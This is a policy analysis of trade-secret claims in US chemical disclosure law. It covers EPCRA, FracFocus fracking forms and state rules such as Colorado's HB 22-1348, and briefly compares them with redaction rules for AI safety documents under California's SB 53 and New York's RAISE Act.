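Konschnik, Holden and Shasteen (2013), in *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws*, a Harvard Law School review of fracking disclosure, contrasted the low rate of secrecy claims under EPCRA with the rate under TSCA, the older chemical law. TSCA did not require companies to justify their claims, and a 1992 report for EPA had found secrecy claims in more than a quarter of companies' notices of substantial risk. From this contrast, they suggested that requiring companies to justify claims in writing, having an agency verify the claims and letting the public challenge them all help to increase disclosure.

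Verification and challenge can hardly explain the low number of claims under EPCRA, since EPA has carried out so few reviews and the public last filed a petition in 1990. Companies might still worry about a review, but probably not very much. The remaining possible explanations are the written justification and some other features of EPCRA that could have the same effect.

EPCRA lets companies withhold only a chemical's identity, while TSCA also let them ask EPA to keep other business information in a notice confidential, such as how they used the chemical. EPCRA would therefore receive fewer claims whatever paperwork it required, so the gap in claims between the two laws exaggerates the effect of the form.

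Another possible explanation for the low number of secrecy claims is that many reported chemicals are too familiar to be worth hiding. The Toxics Release Inventory covers a fixed list that includes benzene, lead and ammonia, and a refinery gains nothing by concealing that it handles benzene. The other inventory covers almost any hazardous chemical, including obscure ones. If familiarity were the main reason for the low numbers, claims should be more common in that inventory.

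The claim counts neither confirm this explanation nor rule it out. Of the 849 claims for 2018 to 2020, 824 concerned that inventory, but plants also report far more chemicals to it than to the Toxics Release Inventory. The 824 claims amount to about 275 a year among some 469,000 reporting facilities. If the average facility reported six chemicals, that would be about one claim per 10,000 chemicals reported, which is about the same as the rate for the Toxics Release Inventory.

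Plants may also avoid having to claim that an ingredient is secret, because the inventory rules often let them report a mixture as a whole instead of listing its components.

The paperwork is unlikely to deter anyone from making a claim. EPA estimates that each claim takes 9.5 hours, or about $583. When the agency consulted nine companies, the few that gave usable figures reported spending between nine minutes and four hours on each chemical. First-time claimants generally take longer, but the form is little work for a company that sends in much the same answers every year. Claims also rose recently to roughly two and a half times their earlier level under the same four criteria, which suggests that the form does little to stop a company that has decided to claim.

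If the form deters companies from making secrecy claims, the signature is probably the reason. A manager has to sign specific statements about patents, customers and competitors and submit them to a federal agency, and some claims that sound fine in a meeting are embarrassing to put in writing. This effect is plausible, but EPA's totals can't be used to measure it because nobody counts the claims that companies considered and dropped.

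### Writing "proprietary" on a fracking form

The fracking registry, FracFocus, shows more directly what happens when companies give no reasons for secrecy. An operator that wanted to keep an ingredient secret could write "proprietary" or "trade secret" in place of its name. By April 2013, eleven states directed or allowed companies to report to FracFocus. The site referred operators to the trade-secret provisions of federal worker-safety rules, but operators did not have to explain how a chemical met them. The registry's staff did not review the forms, and the public could not challenge a claim through the site.

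Konschnik and colleagues found that companies often withheld information on one form that they or others had disclosed on another. CLA-Web, a Halliburton additive that stabilizes clay, appeared only as "proprietary" on one well's form, as "ammonium salt" on a second, and with its full chemical name and CAS number on at least six others. For SUPERMAX, a foaming agent from another supplier, operators at several wells named three ingredients and withheld one as proprietary. At least four other wells' operators listed 22 ingredients and withheld none.

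Some of these inconsistencies may have innocent causes. A company may stop protecting a secret that has lost its value, or an employee may publish it by accident. Different operators also filled in forms for the same product, and one may not have known what the supplier had told another. But publication ends the secret, so later claims for the same ingredient are unfounded.

An EPCRA form would have caught some of these claims, because the company must say whether public sources already link it to the chemical. But the question covers only sources the company knows about, and in 2013 operators could not search across FracFocus forms and had to open them one at a time, so some claims would still have been missed.

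State law could add safeguards that the registry lacked, and state requirements varied a good deal. The table describes the rules as of 2013, except California's, which took effect in 2014.

| State | What the company had to do | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | State that the item was a trade secret and give contact details for the business claiming it | The owner of the land where the well is, owners of adjacent land, or a state agency with relevant authority |
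| Colorado | File a "claim of entitlement" with the state | People "directly and adversely affected or aggrieved" by a violation |
| Louisiana | Give the state the information itself, under a cover sheet marking it as proprietary | Anyone, by requesting the records and suing if refused |
| Ohio | Nothing with the state, if it reported to FracFocus | The landowner, a neighbour, or a person or state agency that the chemicals might harm |
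| California | Give the regulator the information and a written justification | Anyone, by requesting the records |

Under the Texas rule, a company gives no reasons when it files a secrecy claim, which leaves the work of contesting it to objectors. They have two years from the well report to file a challenge, which the state attorney general decides. Only landowners and state agencies can file one, so a family renting a house beside the well cannot. But in 2013, Texas was the only state relying on the FracFocus registry that received a copy of each form.

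In Ohio, the right to object was nearly useless for wells reported to the FracFocus registry. The state had no record of the withheld ingredient, so it had nothing to release. The organizations that ran FracFocus said that public-records laws did not apply to them.

Louisiana's approach was closer to EPCRA's, because the state held the information and had 30 days to decide whether it was proprietary. Arkansas adopted EPCRA's trade-secret rules for its fracking reports. Colorado has since rewritten its rule.

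California's legislature went furthest, deciding in advance that certain facts could never be trade secrets, including the identity of each chemical and the concentration of each additive in the fluid. A supplier could still claim the exact make-up of a product as a trade secret, but had to disclose it to the regulator and justify the claim on five points, including how widely people knew the information and how much it had cost to develop. Few companies will use these rules now, because California has stopped granting new fracking permits.

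Companies should make fewer and narrower secrecy claims under the Californian rule than in Texas, however they justify them, because the legislature had already decided whether chemical names could be kept secret. That question causes most of the trouble elsewhere.

### Redacting AI safety documents

Two state AI laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also address trade secrets, but they cover developers' safety practices and do not require a description of training data. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

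AB 2013, the California law that does cover training data, has no procedure for secrecy claims. A developer that wants to keep a dataset's name secret can write a vaguer summary and does not have to say that it left anything out. A fracking form marked "proprietary" is more informative in that respect, because the reader knows that something is missing.

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their risk assessments in the report and publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

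A developer may redact parts of these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Suppose a developer's framework sets the test score at which it would delay a release, and the developer redacts the score with a note calling it a security-sensitive threshold. That would probably satisfy SB 53. The developer would not have to say whether outside testers already know the score, whether a competitor could use it, or whether anyone could work it out from published results. A chemical plant would have to answer all of these questions, in some form, to withhold the name of an amine.

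SB 53 also does not require the developer to send the redacted passage to the state. No official approves redactions, and the law gives the public no way to petition for their removal. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law sets no separate penalty for a frivolous redaction. The attorney general could presumably demand the original text in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect that the redaction was improper.

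There is a reasonable case for this lighter procedure. Some of the hidden passages could help an attacker, and a state office that held every developer's unredacted documents would be an attractive target. Guarding such files is also expensive. EPA estimated that storing and securing trade-secret claims in the Toxics Release Inventory, which had received 25 claims in three years, had fixed costs of $36,616 a year. Most of an earlier increase in those costs came from outsourced security and monthly audits.

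But this argument better supports letting the developer keep the full text than letting it keep its reasons for secrecy to itself. A state could require a fuller justification without taking custody of the secret. It could also read a sample of the redacted passages at the developer's offices.

New York's legislature originally wanted officials to have more access. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have let a developer publish its safety protocol with "appropriate redactions" to protect trade secrets, among other reasons. The developer would have had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deployed the model and for five years afterwards. The attorney general and the state's homeland-security officials could have read the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required.

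Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with wording close to SB 53's. The amended law follows California's approach to redactions, including the published justification and the five-year retention period. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That office could review redacted documents more actively than anyone in California, but it has not begun enforcing the law.

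Companies send all EPCRA secrecy claims to a single address, so EPA can report how many companies made one in 2019. Redactions under SB 53 are spread across developers' own websites, and the law does not require anyone to count them.

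## How often fracking companies withheld ingredients

Secrecy claims in fracking are easier to count than AI developers' redactions, because an operator that withholds an ingredient's identity still lists an entry for it on a public form, usually with its concentration. Several teams have counted these entries since 2013, and their figures range from 11% to 89%, mostly because they measured different things.

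### What the studies counted

In a 2013 Harvard review, Konschnik and colleagues cited a figure of about 20% for the share of fracking chemicals that companies did not disclose. Their own evidence covered seven products, including SUPERMAX. It proved that companies made inconsistent claims, but seven products were too few to show how often.

EPA's *Analysis of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Data from the FracFocus Chemical Disclosure Registry* (2015) counted secrecy claims on a much larger scale, because the registry's managers gave EPA 39,136 forms in bulk. EPA's staff and contractors wrote software to extract the contents, then removed duplicates, forms the software could not read, and forms for wells fractured outside the study period of January 2011 to February 2013. On the remaining 36,544 forms, operators had used 239 different terms to mark an ingredient as secret. At least one secret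 ingredient appeared on 25,796 forms, or 71%, and those forms had five on average. Operators claimed secrecy for 129,311 of the 1,218,003 ingredient records (individual lines on the forms), or 11%.

Konschnik then returned to the registry with Archana Dayalu, a Harvard doctoral student. Their paper, *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (2016), analysed 96,449 forms that companies had filed between March 2011 and April 2015. According to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*, they found a withholding rate of 16.5% from 2013 onwards, compared with EPA's 11% for the earlier period. They also found that differences between state laws did not seem to affect how much companies withheld.

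*Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) found that 681,282 of 3,818,187 records (18%) were withheld. Its counts by type of form add up to 95,899 forms with something missing, or 89% of all forms.

*Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2023) has the longest series on withholding, covering every year from 2014 to 2022. It uses the registry's data, cleaned up with a free tool called Open-FF. Operators withheld at least one ingredient on 79.3% of forms in 2014 and 87.5% in 2022. The paper also gives the first estimate of the weight of the withheld material, 10.4 billion pounds over the nine years.

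| Study | Period | Forms | Forms with a withheld ingredient | Ingredient records withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | January 2011 to February 2013 | 36,544 | 71% | 11% |
| Konschnik and Dayalu | March 2011 to April 2015 | 96,449 | – | 16.5% (from 2013) |
| Trickey and colleagues | 2011 to 2018 | 108,137 | 89% | 18% |
| Underhill and colleagues | 2014 to 2022 | About 132,000 | 83% | – |

Some of the variation comes from differing definitions. Trickey and colleagues treated a form as incomplete if any ingredient had an invalid CAS number, while Underhill and colleagues counted only lines that an operator had explicitly marked as secret. This difference probably explains most of the gap between 89% and 83%, but it cannot explain the gap between 71% and 11%, both of which EPA found in the same set of forms.

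### One form, measured three ways

Take an invented form for a well that used 25 million pounds of fluid, close to the typical amount in 2014. The form has 20 lines. Water makes up 89% of the fluid, sand 10.5%, and 18 chemical additives the remaining 0.5%, which is roughly the mix that EPA found. The operator marks three of the additives as proprietary:

- an ingredient of the friction reducer, at 0.05% of the fluid (12,500 pounds)
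- a surfactant, at 0.02% (5,000 pounds)
- an ingredient of the corrosion inhibitor, at 0.002% (500 pounds)

This form counts toward the withholding rate, which is the share of forms that leave out at least one ingredient. It would count the same if the operator had withheld one additive or all 18. The operator withheld 3 of the form's 20 records (15%), which made up 18,000 pounds, or 0.07% of the fluid's mass.

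The table compares this form with two variations. In one, the operator replaces some of the sand with coated grains, which make up 1% of the fluid, and marks them as proprietary too. In the other, it uses the original recipe in a well that takes six times as much fluid.

| Measure | Original form | Coated grains also withheld | Original recipe, six times the fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an ingredient withheld? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
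| Share of records withheld | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| Mass withheld | 18,000 lb | 268,000 lb | 108,000 lb |
| Share of mass withheld | 0.07% | 1.07% | 0.07% |

The share of forms that withhold at least one ingredient is high even when companies claim few ingredients as trade secrets, because each form lists so many. If operators withheld each of 18 additives with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, about 85% of forms would be missing something. This rate is useful to a neighbour or doctor who wants to know whether the list for one well is complete, but it is a poor guide to how freely companies claim secrecy.

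The share of records is better for that purpose, but it can understate withholding because one withheld line may cover several chemicals. If SUPERMAX had the same formula on every form, the one proprietary line beside its three named ingredients covered 19 others. A count of records would then show 25% of its ingredients withheld, when the true share was 86%. Trickey and colleagues preferred the share of forms for this reason, and because a single hidden chemical may be the dangerous one.

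Mass is useful to people who treat or dispose of the waste water, but it is a poor measure of danger. A few hundred pounds of a biocide could harm a nearby water supply more than many tonnes of coated sand.

### Why the withheld mass grew so fast

Operators withheld the identity of 728 million pounds of material in 2014 and 2.96 billion pounds in 2022, about four times as much. That is a compound growth rate of about 19% a year, though Underhill and colleagues give the average increase as 43.7% a year. The total fell by almost half between 2014 and 2016 before it rose.

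Over the same eight years, the number of fracturing jobs fell from 27,662 to 12,797, but the median water use per job rose from 2.6 million gallons to 16 million. The industry therefore pumped roughly 2.8 times as much fluid in total. An operator that kept the same recipe and secrecy claims would have withheld about six times the mass of ingredients per well.

Larger jobs explain only part of the growth, because the withheld share of the fluid also rose, from about 0.10% to 0.15% on these rough figures. The increase came from proppants, the solid grains that hold the cracks open. Proppants weigh far more than the chemical additives, so a few claims for them can cover more weight than thousands of other claims.

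Excluding proppants, there were 149,141 withheld records in 2014, with an average mass of 4,880 pounds, according to the paper. They add up to 728 million pounds, nearly all of the mass withheld that year. In 2022 there were 43,595, with an average of 16,499 pounds. They add up to 719 million pounds, about a quarter of that year's total. Nearly all the growth in withheld mass between the two years was therefore in material that operators described as proppant. Some of the 2014 total was probably proppant under a vaguer name, because describing an ingredient is voluntary.

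Underhill and colleagues think new technology explains the claims. Suppliers used to sell plain quartz sand, but many now also sell ceramic beads and resin-coated grains, and they keep the coatings secret. Some of the resins are toxic, so these claims can matter for health as well as for weight.

In the same figures, withheld records for chemicals other than proppants fell from about 5.4 per job to 3.4, even as the share of forms with a withheld ingredient rose. The drop may be a real improvement. It may also reflect bundling, in which an operator enters several chemicals on one line, or the spread of the systems approach, a format that lists all ingredients together.

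### What would show abuse

A high withholding rate can be legitimate. If 87% of operators bought a friction reducer with a truly secret polymer from the same supplier, then 87% of forms would contain a valid claim. Evidence of abuse would have to show that companies claimed secrecy for facts that competitors already knew, or for more of a product than the secret part.

The Harvard review has examples of operators withholding ingredients at some wells that were disclosed at others. At seven wells, operators marked all of the scale inhibitor TSC-6755 as proprietary. At dozens of others, they named its two ingredients, one of which was common salt. For the friction reducer TFR-21L, one Oklahoma form listed no ingredients, while the forms for at least 22 other wells listed five and withheld only the CAS number of an acrylamide polymer. If that product contained a secret, it was probably the polymer,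 and the claim at the Oklahoma well was far too broad.

These examples are good evidence that some trade secret claims were invalid, even allowing for operators who knew less than others. But a claim made before anyone had published the ingredient may have been valid at the time, and the review does not list the forms in date order.

Researchers could now run a much better test, because the registry has let users download its data in bulk since May 2015. They could find the first form that fully names each product's ingredients, then count later secrecy claims for that product. Konschnik and colleagues suggested that regulators consider penalties for such claims. The test would not work on forms that use the systems approach, because they do not show which product an ingredient belongs to.

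Trade secret claims for common materials are weaker evidence of unnecessary secrecy than they look. Companies claimed the ingredient of a crosslinker called CX-14 as a trade secret at many wells, while one form listed it as a light petroleum distillate that EPA found on 65% of forms. But the secret may be how the company uses the chemical, as with the dye factory's amine, or a new coating on a grain that is mostly quartz.

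A trade secret claim is harder to defend when the same line names the chemical. Underhill and colleagues found lines that had "proprietary" in the CAS number field but named a specific substance, such as ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze, or 1,4-dioxane, which can cause cancer. If the name is right, the operator published the supposed secret. The names are not always right, since operators often copy what a supplier tells them, and the registry advises users to rely on the CAS number. The team ignored the names when it counted claims, so its 83% includes some forms that gave specific names for chemicals they claimed as secret.

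### Did companies disclose more when reporting was voluntary?

In Konschnik and Dayalu's comparison, companies seem to have become more secretive once states required them to report. The result surprised the researchers, according to Harvard Law School's account of the study. Konschnik told Inside Climate News that she had expected a "growing comfort level" with disclosure as more states adopted the registry.

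An increase in withholding once disclosure became compulsory could mean that companies were using secrecy claims to get around the law. It could also result from several differences between the two groups of forms, even if no company changed its behaviour.

The early volunteers were probably the companies most willing to disclose. When states made reporting compulsory, reluctant companies joined and may have raised the average rate of withholding. The laws also widened what companies had to list. The original form pointed operators towards the hazardous chemicals on workers' safety sheets, but at least six states that used the registry required companies to list every chemical they deliberately added. Konschnik and colleagues noted in 2013 that companies claimed secrecy more often for chemicals not on the safety sheets.

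The form also changed. From June 2013, operators had to use a version that did not accept a blank CAS number. Before then, a company could leave the field empty, and EPA did not count a blank as a secrecy claim. Some operators that had left the field blank may later have written "proprietary", which would raise the number of secrecy claims even though they withheld no more than before.

The early forms were less informative than one would expect from the 11% figure. EPA could match only 65% of their records to a valid CAS number, partly because its software misread some forms. Trickey and colleagues, who used only later versions of the form, could identify the chemical in 82% of records. The public therefore probably learned more from compulsory reporting, and the rise in secrecy claims from 11% to 16.5% is weak evidence of abuse.

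California is a better test of what companies do when the law gives them less choice. EPA found at least one withheld ingredient on 80% of the state's forms for 2011 to early 2013, when California had no disclosure requirement. After the state's ban on secret chemical identities took effect in 2014, Underhill and colleagues found secrecy claims on only 8 of 2,253 forms, all for offshore wells or jobs that had begun in December 2013. Operators kept fracking in California while naming their chemicals, so secrecy about the names was not essential to their business there. The earlier claims may still have been valid, because a company may give up a real secret rather than stop drilling.

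### The suppliers' reply

Additive suppliers respond that a good formula is expensive to develop and easy to copy once published. The traditional form lends this argument some support because it lists each product's brand name, purpose, and ingredients, along with the maximum concentration of each ingredient in the product. A rival that reads a complete entry learns much of the recipe. Trickey and colleagues give the example of Halliburton's corrosion inhibitor HAI-404M, which a traditional form would show with all of its ingredients beside it. Konschnik and colleagues, who severely criticized the registry, also accepted that trade secret protection is critical for rewarding new products.

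Suppliers can also point out that they disclose most of the ingredients in their products. Halliburton made more trade secret claims than any other supplier named on the forms, 25,531 between 2014 and 2022, but these covered 6.8% of the ingredients reported for its products. The share was 9.9% for Chemplex and 13.9% for FTSI. These figures suggest that suppliers choose which ingredients to withhold. The figures exclude any forms that use the systems approach and another 131,193 claims that named no supplier.

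The argument for secrecy is weaker for a chemical's identity than for its exact proportion. Suppliers could often protect a recipe by withholding the amounts, or which product contained which ingredients, while still disclosing what went into the ground. The trade secret claims don't show whether competitors copied formulas that companies did disclose.

The registry also does not show how many claims were valid. Operators did not have to give reasons, so there is no record of what a formula cost to develop, who already knew it, or whether a laboratory could identify the ingredient from a sample. The evidence suggests that some claims were plainly invalid and others too broad, but the share that would fail a proper review is unknown. A regulator could estimate this share by demanding reasons for a random sample of a few hundred claims.

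### What researchers could not study

When a company withholds a chemical's name, the chemical is difficult to find in drinking water because laboratories usually test for particular substances and cannot test for an additive they don't know about. Underhill and colleagues say the secrecy also limits studies of how people are exposed and computer models of where a chemical might travel underground.

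Secrecy also affects research on the disclosed chemicals. EPA had to leave secret ingredients out of its statistics. Its finding that operators used methanol at 71% of wells is therefore a minimum, since operators at other wells may have kept methanol secret.

Much of the health research has instead compared people who live near wells with people who live farther away. Some Pennsylvania studies looked at births and hospital admissions for heart failure. Such comparisons can show that illness is more common near wells, but they can't easily show whether a chemical, truck exhaust or something else is responsible. More recently, ingredient names have also become useful for treating oilfield waste water, which companies and governments in dry regions are interested in using for irrigation and dust control. Treatment plant operators need to know what to remove.

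The most important study to run into these problems was EPA's national assessment of fracking and drinking water, which included the FracFocus analysis. Congress urged the study in 2010 and EPA finished it in 2016. According to Underhill and colleagues, EPA found evidence that fracking could affect drinking water, particularly through surface spills, badly built wells and poorly treated wastewater. A draft also said there was no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts". *Industry is Wrong to Argue Fracking is Risk-Free*, from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, notes that EPA's scientific advisers criticized that sentence and the final version left it out.

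EPA also reported that it had incomplete information on the chemicals companies used, the compounds these might form underground, and the make-up of the waste water. It often did not know exactly where companies had fractured the rock or where nearby sources of drinking water were. It lacked local measurements of water quality from before and after fracking, and in many places other industries could have caused the same pollution.

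Secrecy claims were therefore one obstacle among several, and probably not the largest. Toxicity data were poor even for chemicals that EPA could name. Trickey and colleagues report that 986 of 1,084 chemicals in fracking fluids lacked the evidence needed to set a safe daily dose for long-term exposure. Full disclosure would not have filled that gap or supplied the missing water tests, but toxicologists could not begin studying the withheld chemicals without knowing their names.

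On September 9, 2026, EPA took down five web pages about the study, including its home page and a page on its research and methods, making the study harder for the public to find. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), which monitors federal websites, documented the removals in *EPA Removes Study on Impacts of Hydraulic Fracturing From Website* (2026), which links to copies of the pages from the day before.

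Some of the material survives on government sites too. EPA's January 2025 snapshot of its website includes *About the Study*, and an earlier snapshot includes the FracFocus analysis. But Santarsiero (2026) reports in *The EPA is quietly killing its web archive* that the agency has scheduled its online archive, which holds tens of thousands of documents on contamination and other subjects, for deletion. Researchers who want to check what EPA could not find out about fracking chemicals may soon have to rely on copies that outside groups have saved.

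## Publishing ingredients without the formula

A company can protect a recipe without hiding what is in it. Food labels, for example, list the ingredients but not the exact quantities or the method. *Oil & Gas Chemicals Still Secret in Colorado* (Horwitt, 2025), a report for Physicians for Social Responsibility and other campaign groups, compares Colorado's fracking law to those labels.

Fracking fluid is harder to label than food because it mixes products from competing suppliers. A supplier may not mind people knowing that a chemical went into a well, as long as they cannot tell that it came from the supplier's product. To allow for this, the systems approach has the operator list the products it used and, separately, the ingredients of all the products together.

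### One corrosion inhibitor on two forms

Trickey and colleagues illustrate the difference with Halliburton's HAI-404M, which protects steel pipe from corrosion. Its ingredients include benzylquinolinium chloride, isopropanol and methanol. Suppose that a well used HAI-404M and two imaginary products. A traditional form would show each product's ingredients beside it:

| Product | Purpose | Ingredients |
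|---|---|---|
| HAI-404M | Corrosion inhibitor | Benzylquinolinium chloride, isopropanol, methanol |
| Product A | Friction reducer | Light petroleum distillate, polyacrylamide |
| Product B | Biocide | Glutaraldehyde, methanol |

A systems-approach form would give the same chemicals without linking them to products:

| Products used | Ingredients of all products |
|---|---|
| HAI-404M (corrosion inhibitor), Product A (friction reducer), Product B (biocide) | Benzylquinolinium chloride, glutaraldehyde, isopropanol, light petroleum distillate, methanol, polyacrylamide |

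A rival who reads the traditional form learns what is in HAI-404M and roughly how much of each ingredient. With the other form, the rival has to guess which ingredients belong to which product. A chemist would easily guess that the benzylquinolinium chloride is in the corrosion inhibitor, because related compounds are common in such products. But the isopropanol could belong to any of the three products, and the form doesn't show that two of them contain methanol.

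The rival could learn more by comparing wells. If isopropanol appears wherever an operator uses HAI-404M and disappears when the operator changes to another inhibitor, it is probably an ingredient. With the registry's bulk data, the comparison would be quick for a popular product. The systems approach therefore makes copying harder without preventing it, and it protects a product's proportions better than its ingredients. Halliburton has little to lose in this case, since it has published the three names itself.

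People who live near the well learn almost the same things from either form, because both name the six chemicals that went underground. The systems approach is less useful to a doctor treating a worker splashed with undiluted HAI-404M, because the doctor needs to know what was in that product.

### Generic names and concentration ranges

A company can also publish one of two weaker substitutes in place of a secret. One is a generic name, like the "amine compound" in the dye factory's report. Some generic names are much more useful than others. Horwitt lists twelve that appeared on FracFocus forms for 15 wells at the Arnold site in Weld County, Colorado. "Acrylamide copolymer", which accounted for 1.28 million pounds, at least identifies a family of chemicals, but a reader learns almost nothing from "organic salt" or "polymer".

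Even a fairly specific generic name can leave a laboratory with too many possibilities. Another generic name used at the Arnold site was "ethoxylated alcohols". Colorado's oil and gas regulator, the Energy & Carbon Management Commission, includes at least nine substances that fit this description in the 2023 chemical list of its *2025 Annual Report of Chemical Disclosures in Downhole Oil and Gas Production* (2025). A summary of AI training data that mentions only "publicly available web pages" has a similar weakness.

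The other substitute is a concentration range, such as 10% to 30% methanol instead of 17%. This protects the exact recipe but still gives a doctor or water engineer an idea of how much to expect. A range is of little use without the chemical's name, so it works best alongside an ingredient list.

### Why the optional format failed

A US Department of Energy panel recommended the systems approach in 2014, and in 2015 FracFocus said it would make reporting more transparent. Konschnik and Dayalu also hoped it would reduce withholding. Baker Hughes, a large oilfield-services company, adopted it as part of a well-publicized plan to disclose more.

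Between 2013 and 2016, operators could choose the format but used it for only 1,036 of 73,899 forms. The early results were still encouraging. According to Trickey and colleagues, 56% of those 1,036 forms withheld at least one ingredient, compared with 91% of traditional forms.

In April 2016 FracFocus made the systems approach the default, though operators could still choose the traditional form. This let Trickey and colleagues test whether the early promise lasted. They identified the new format among their 108,137 forms by searching for phrases such as "listed below" in the fields for an ingredient's name or CAS number, and compared the two formats in each quarter.

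| Period | Systems approach: forms with a withheld ingredient | Traditional: forms with a withheld ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Optional, before April 2016 | 56% of 1,036 | 91% of 72,863 |
| July to September 2016 | 76% of 1,262 | 93% of 1,304 |
| October to December 2018 | 88% of 1,025 | 85% of 1,004 |

The new format's 17-point advantage had disappeared by the end of 2018. The three-point gap in the other direction is too small to suggest that the new format made companies more secretive.

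The format failed, probably mainly because it removed one motive for secrecy but not the right to withhold ingredients. Writing "proprietary" was as easy on the new form as on the old one. A supplier might still have done so because it feared that rivals would work out the formula anyway, because it wanted to avoid bad publicity about a toxic ingredient, or out of habit.

The early result was also misleading because the operators that chose the new format in 2014 or 2015, like the first volunteers on FracFocus, were probably unusually willing to disclose or had suppliers that were. The gap between 56% and 91% therefore reflected differences between the companies using each form, as well as any effect of the form itself.

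To reduce this problem, Trickey and colleagues followed 205 operators that had never used the systems approach before 2016. The 33 that switched completely withheld an ingredient on 92% of their old forms and 78% of their new ones. The rate also fell among the 50 that kept using traditional forms, from 98% to 95%, perhaps because the new software warned users about invalid CAS numbers. The new format may therefore have caused a drop of about 11 points. But operators chose whether to switch, and the figures average nearly three years in which withholding on the new form rose.

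The format may also have led companies to disclose more in ways the withholding rate doesn't measure, because a form counts as withholding if even one ingredient is withheld. Acrylamide, which can damage nerves, appeared on 31% of systems-approach forms and 11% of traditional ones after the change. Companies may have been naming a chemical they had previously hidden. But ethylene glycol was less common on systems-approach forms (36% against 50%), so differences in products or operators could explain both gaps.

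Suppliers often controlled the information as well. An operator could choose the format but could not name an ingredient that its supplier had not disclosed. The Colorado legislature later gave this as a reason for requiring suppliers to disclose.

Every form from Virginia and California after the 2016 change used the systems approach. Virginia's operators still withheld an ingredient on 139 of 281 forms, or about half. The national rate was 85%, so the format may have helped there. California's operators, who were already barred from hiding a chemical's identity, withheld nothing on 370 forms. From January 2016, California's own reporting system accepted only unlinked lists. Pennsylvania passed a law for a state registry in 2012 but never opened the public website.

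### How Colorado's law works

Colorado went further than California by applying the same idea to all chemicals in "downhole operations", a phrase that later caused a dispute. Governor Jared Polis signed the law on June 8, 2022, according to the Sierra Club (2022), which had campaigned for it. Companies had to comply from July 31, 2023.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 22-1348* (2022) requires suppliers and operators to give the state different information, which the state then combines. If Halliburton sold HAI-404M for use in a Colorado well, the procedure would be as follows:

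1. At least 30 days before the first sale, Halliburton gives the regulator the product's name and the name and CAS number of every ingredient, including any it considers a trade secret. It also declares that it has not intentionally added PFAS, a group of toxic chemicals that persist in the environment.
2. Within 120 days of starting work, the operator reports that it used HAI-404M in a particular well, how much it used, and which other products it used.
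3. Within another 30 days, the regulator publishes one alphabetical list of the ingredients of all the products, with their CAS numbers. The list leaves out product names and the quantity of each chemical.

The law bars the regulator from protecting the name or CAS number of any ingredient as a trade secret, but formulas and manufacturing processes remain protected. According to the Colorado Energy & Carbon Management Commission's guide for companies, *Chemical Disclosure*, suppliers may withhold only the exact quantities of individual ingredients.

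The law also covers manufacturers that refuse to share a recipe with the companies they supply. A distributor that cannot find out what is in a product must give the state the manufacturer's name, and the state must then get the ingredients from the manufacturer. The company that knows the ingredients therefore has to disclose them even if it never deals with the well's operator, which a better form could not ensure.

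Operators must also send the finished list to people who might not look for it, including residents, tenants and schools within half a mile, local emergency services, and some public water systems, which can be up to 15 miles downstream.

In practice, the combined list separates ingredients from products. The regulator's annual report lists benzylquinolinium chloride, under another chemical name, at one well in 2023 and one in 2024. It lists methanol at 475 wells in 2023 and 1,100 in 2024. Neither entry shows whether anyone used HAI-404M.

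Formulas are less protected than they appear from the state's website alone, because Colorado operators must also file with FracFocus. A rival can look up a well there, see which products the operator used and which ingredients it marked as secret, and then look for new names on the state's list. At the Arnold site, the state named two chemicals that were missing from the FracFocus forms. Both were resins made from formaldehyde and phenols, and they closely match "oxyalkylated nonyl phenolic resin" and "oxyalkylated phenolic resin" among the twelve generic names. If the FracFocus forms also showed which products contained those resins, a rival could use the two registries to link ingredients to products, which the law was meant to prevent, though the proportions would still be secret.

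Industry representatives had a different objection. Lynn Granger of the American Petroleum Institute's Colorado branch told legislators that the law would duplicate the national registry, The Denver Gazette reported. But the overlap proved useful because outsiders could check one registry against the other.

### From 39% to 97%

The state was due to publish its first lists in December 2023 but did not do so until September 2024, after the Colorado branch of Physicians for Social Responsibility filed a public-records request.

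Open-FF, the project that cleans up FracFocus data, then counted the missing lists for Horwitt's report. Using FracFocus, it identified 1,114 Colorado wells where fracking had taken place since the law took effect and had started at least 150 days before May 1, 2025, long enough for the state to have published a list. Open-FF found lists on the state's website for 439 of them, or 39%.

The other 675 wells had no list. Chevron and its subsidiaries operated 377 of them. Twenty of the 31 companies in the count had no disclosures on the website. Operators had marked some ingredients as trade secrets in their FracFocus reports for the 675 wells, and Horwitt estimates that these ingredients weighed at least 30 million pounds.

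These figures do not show who was at fault. The regulator told Physicians for Social Responsibility in March 2025 that some companies had not complied. By March 10 it had received reports from 21 operators, while Open-FF could identify at least 29 that were subject to the law. A week later the state's website showed only nine operators, so the state had apparently not published everything it had received.

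The published lists were not always complete either. Twelve ingredients at the Arnold site were secret, but the state's list had only two chemicals that were not already named on FracFocus. Horwitt treats this as evidence that ten were missing. The true number may be smaller, because an ingredient kept secret in one product may be named openly in another. For example, the "hydrotreated distillate" at Arnold could be the common petroleum distillate that many operators name.

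Filing improved quickly after Horwitt's report. Capital & Main's October 2025 investigation, *Oil and Gas Companies Used Banned Toxic Chemicals Near the Rocky Mountains*, reports that the regulator's director, Julie Murphy, said in July that the agency had sent more than a dozen warning letters. The agency closed most of the cases once the companies filed their reports. On September 3, Murphy told a public meeting that compliance had reached about 97%.

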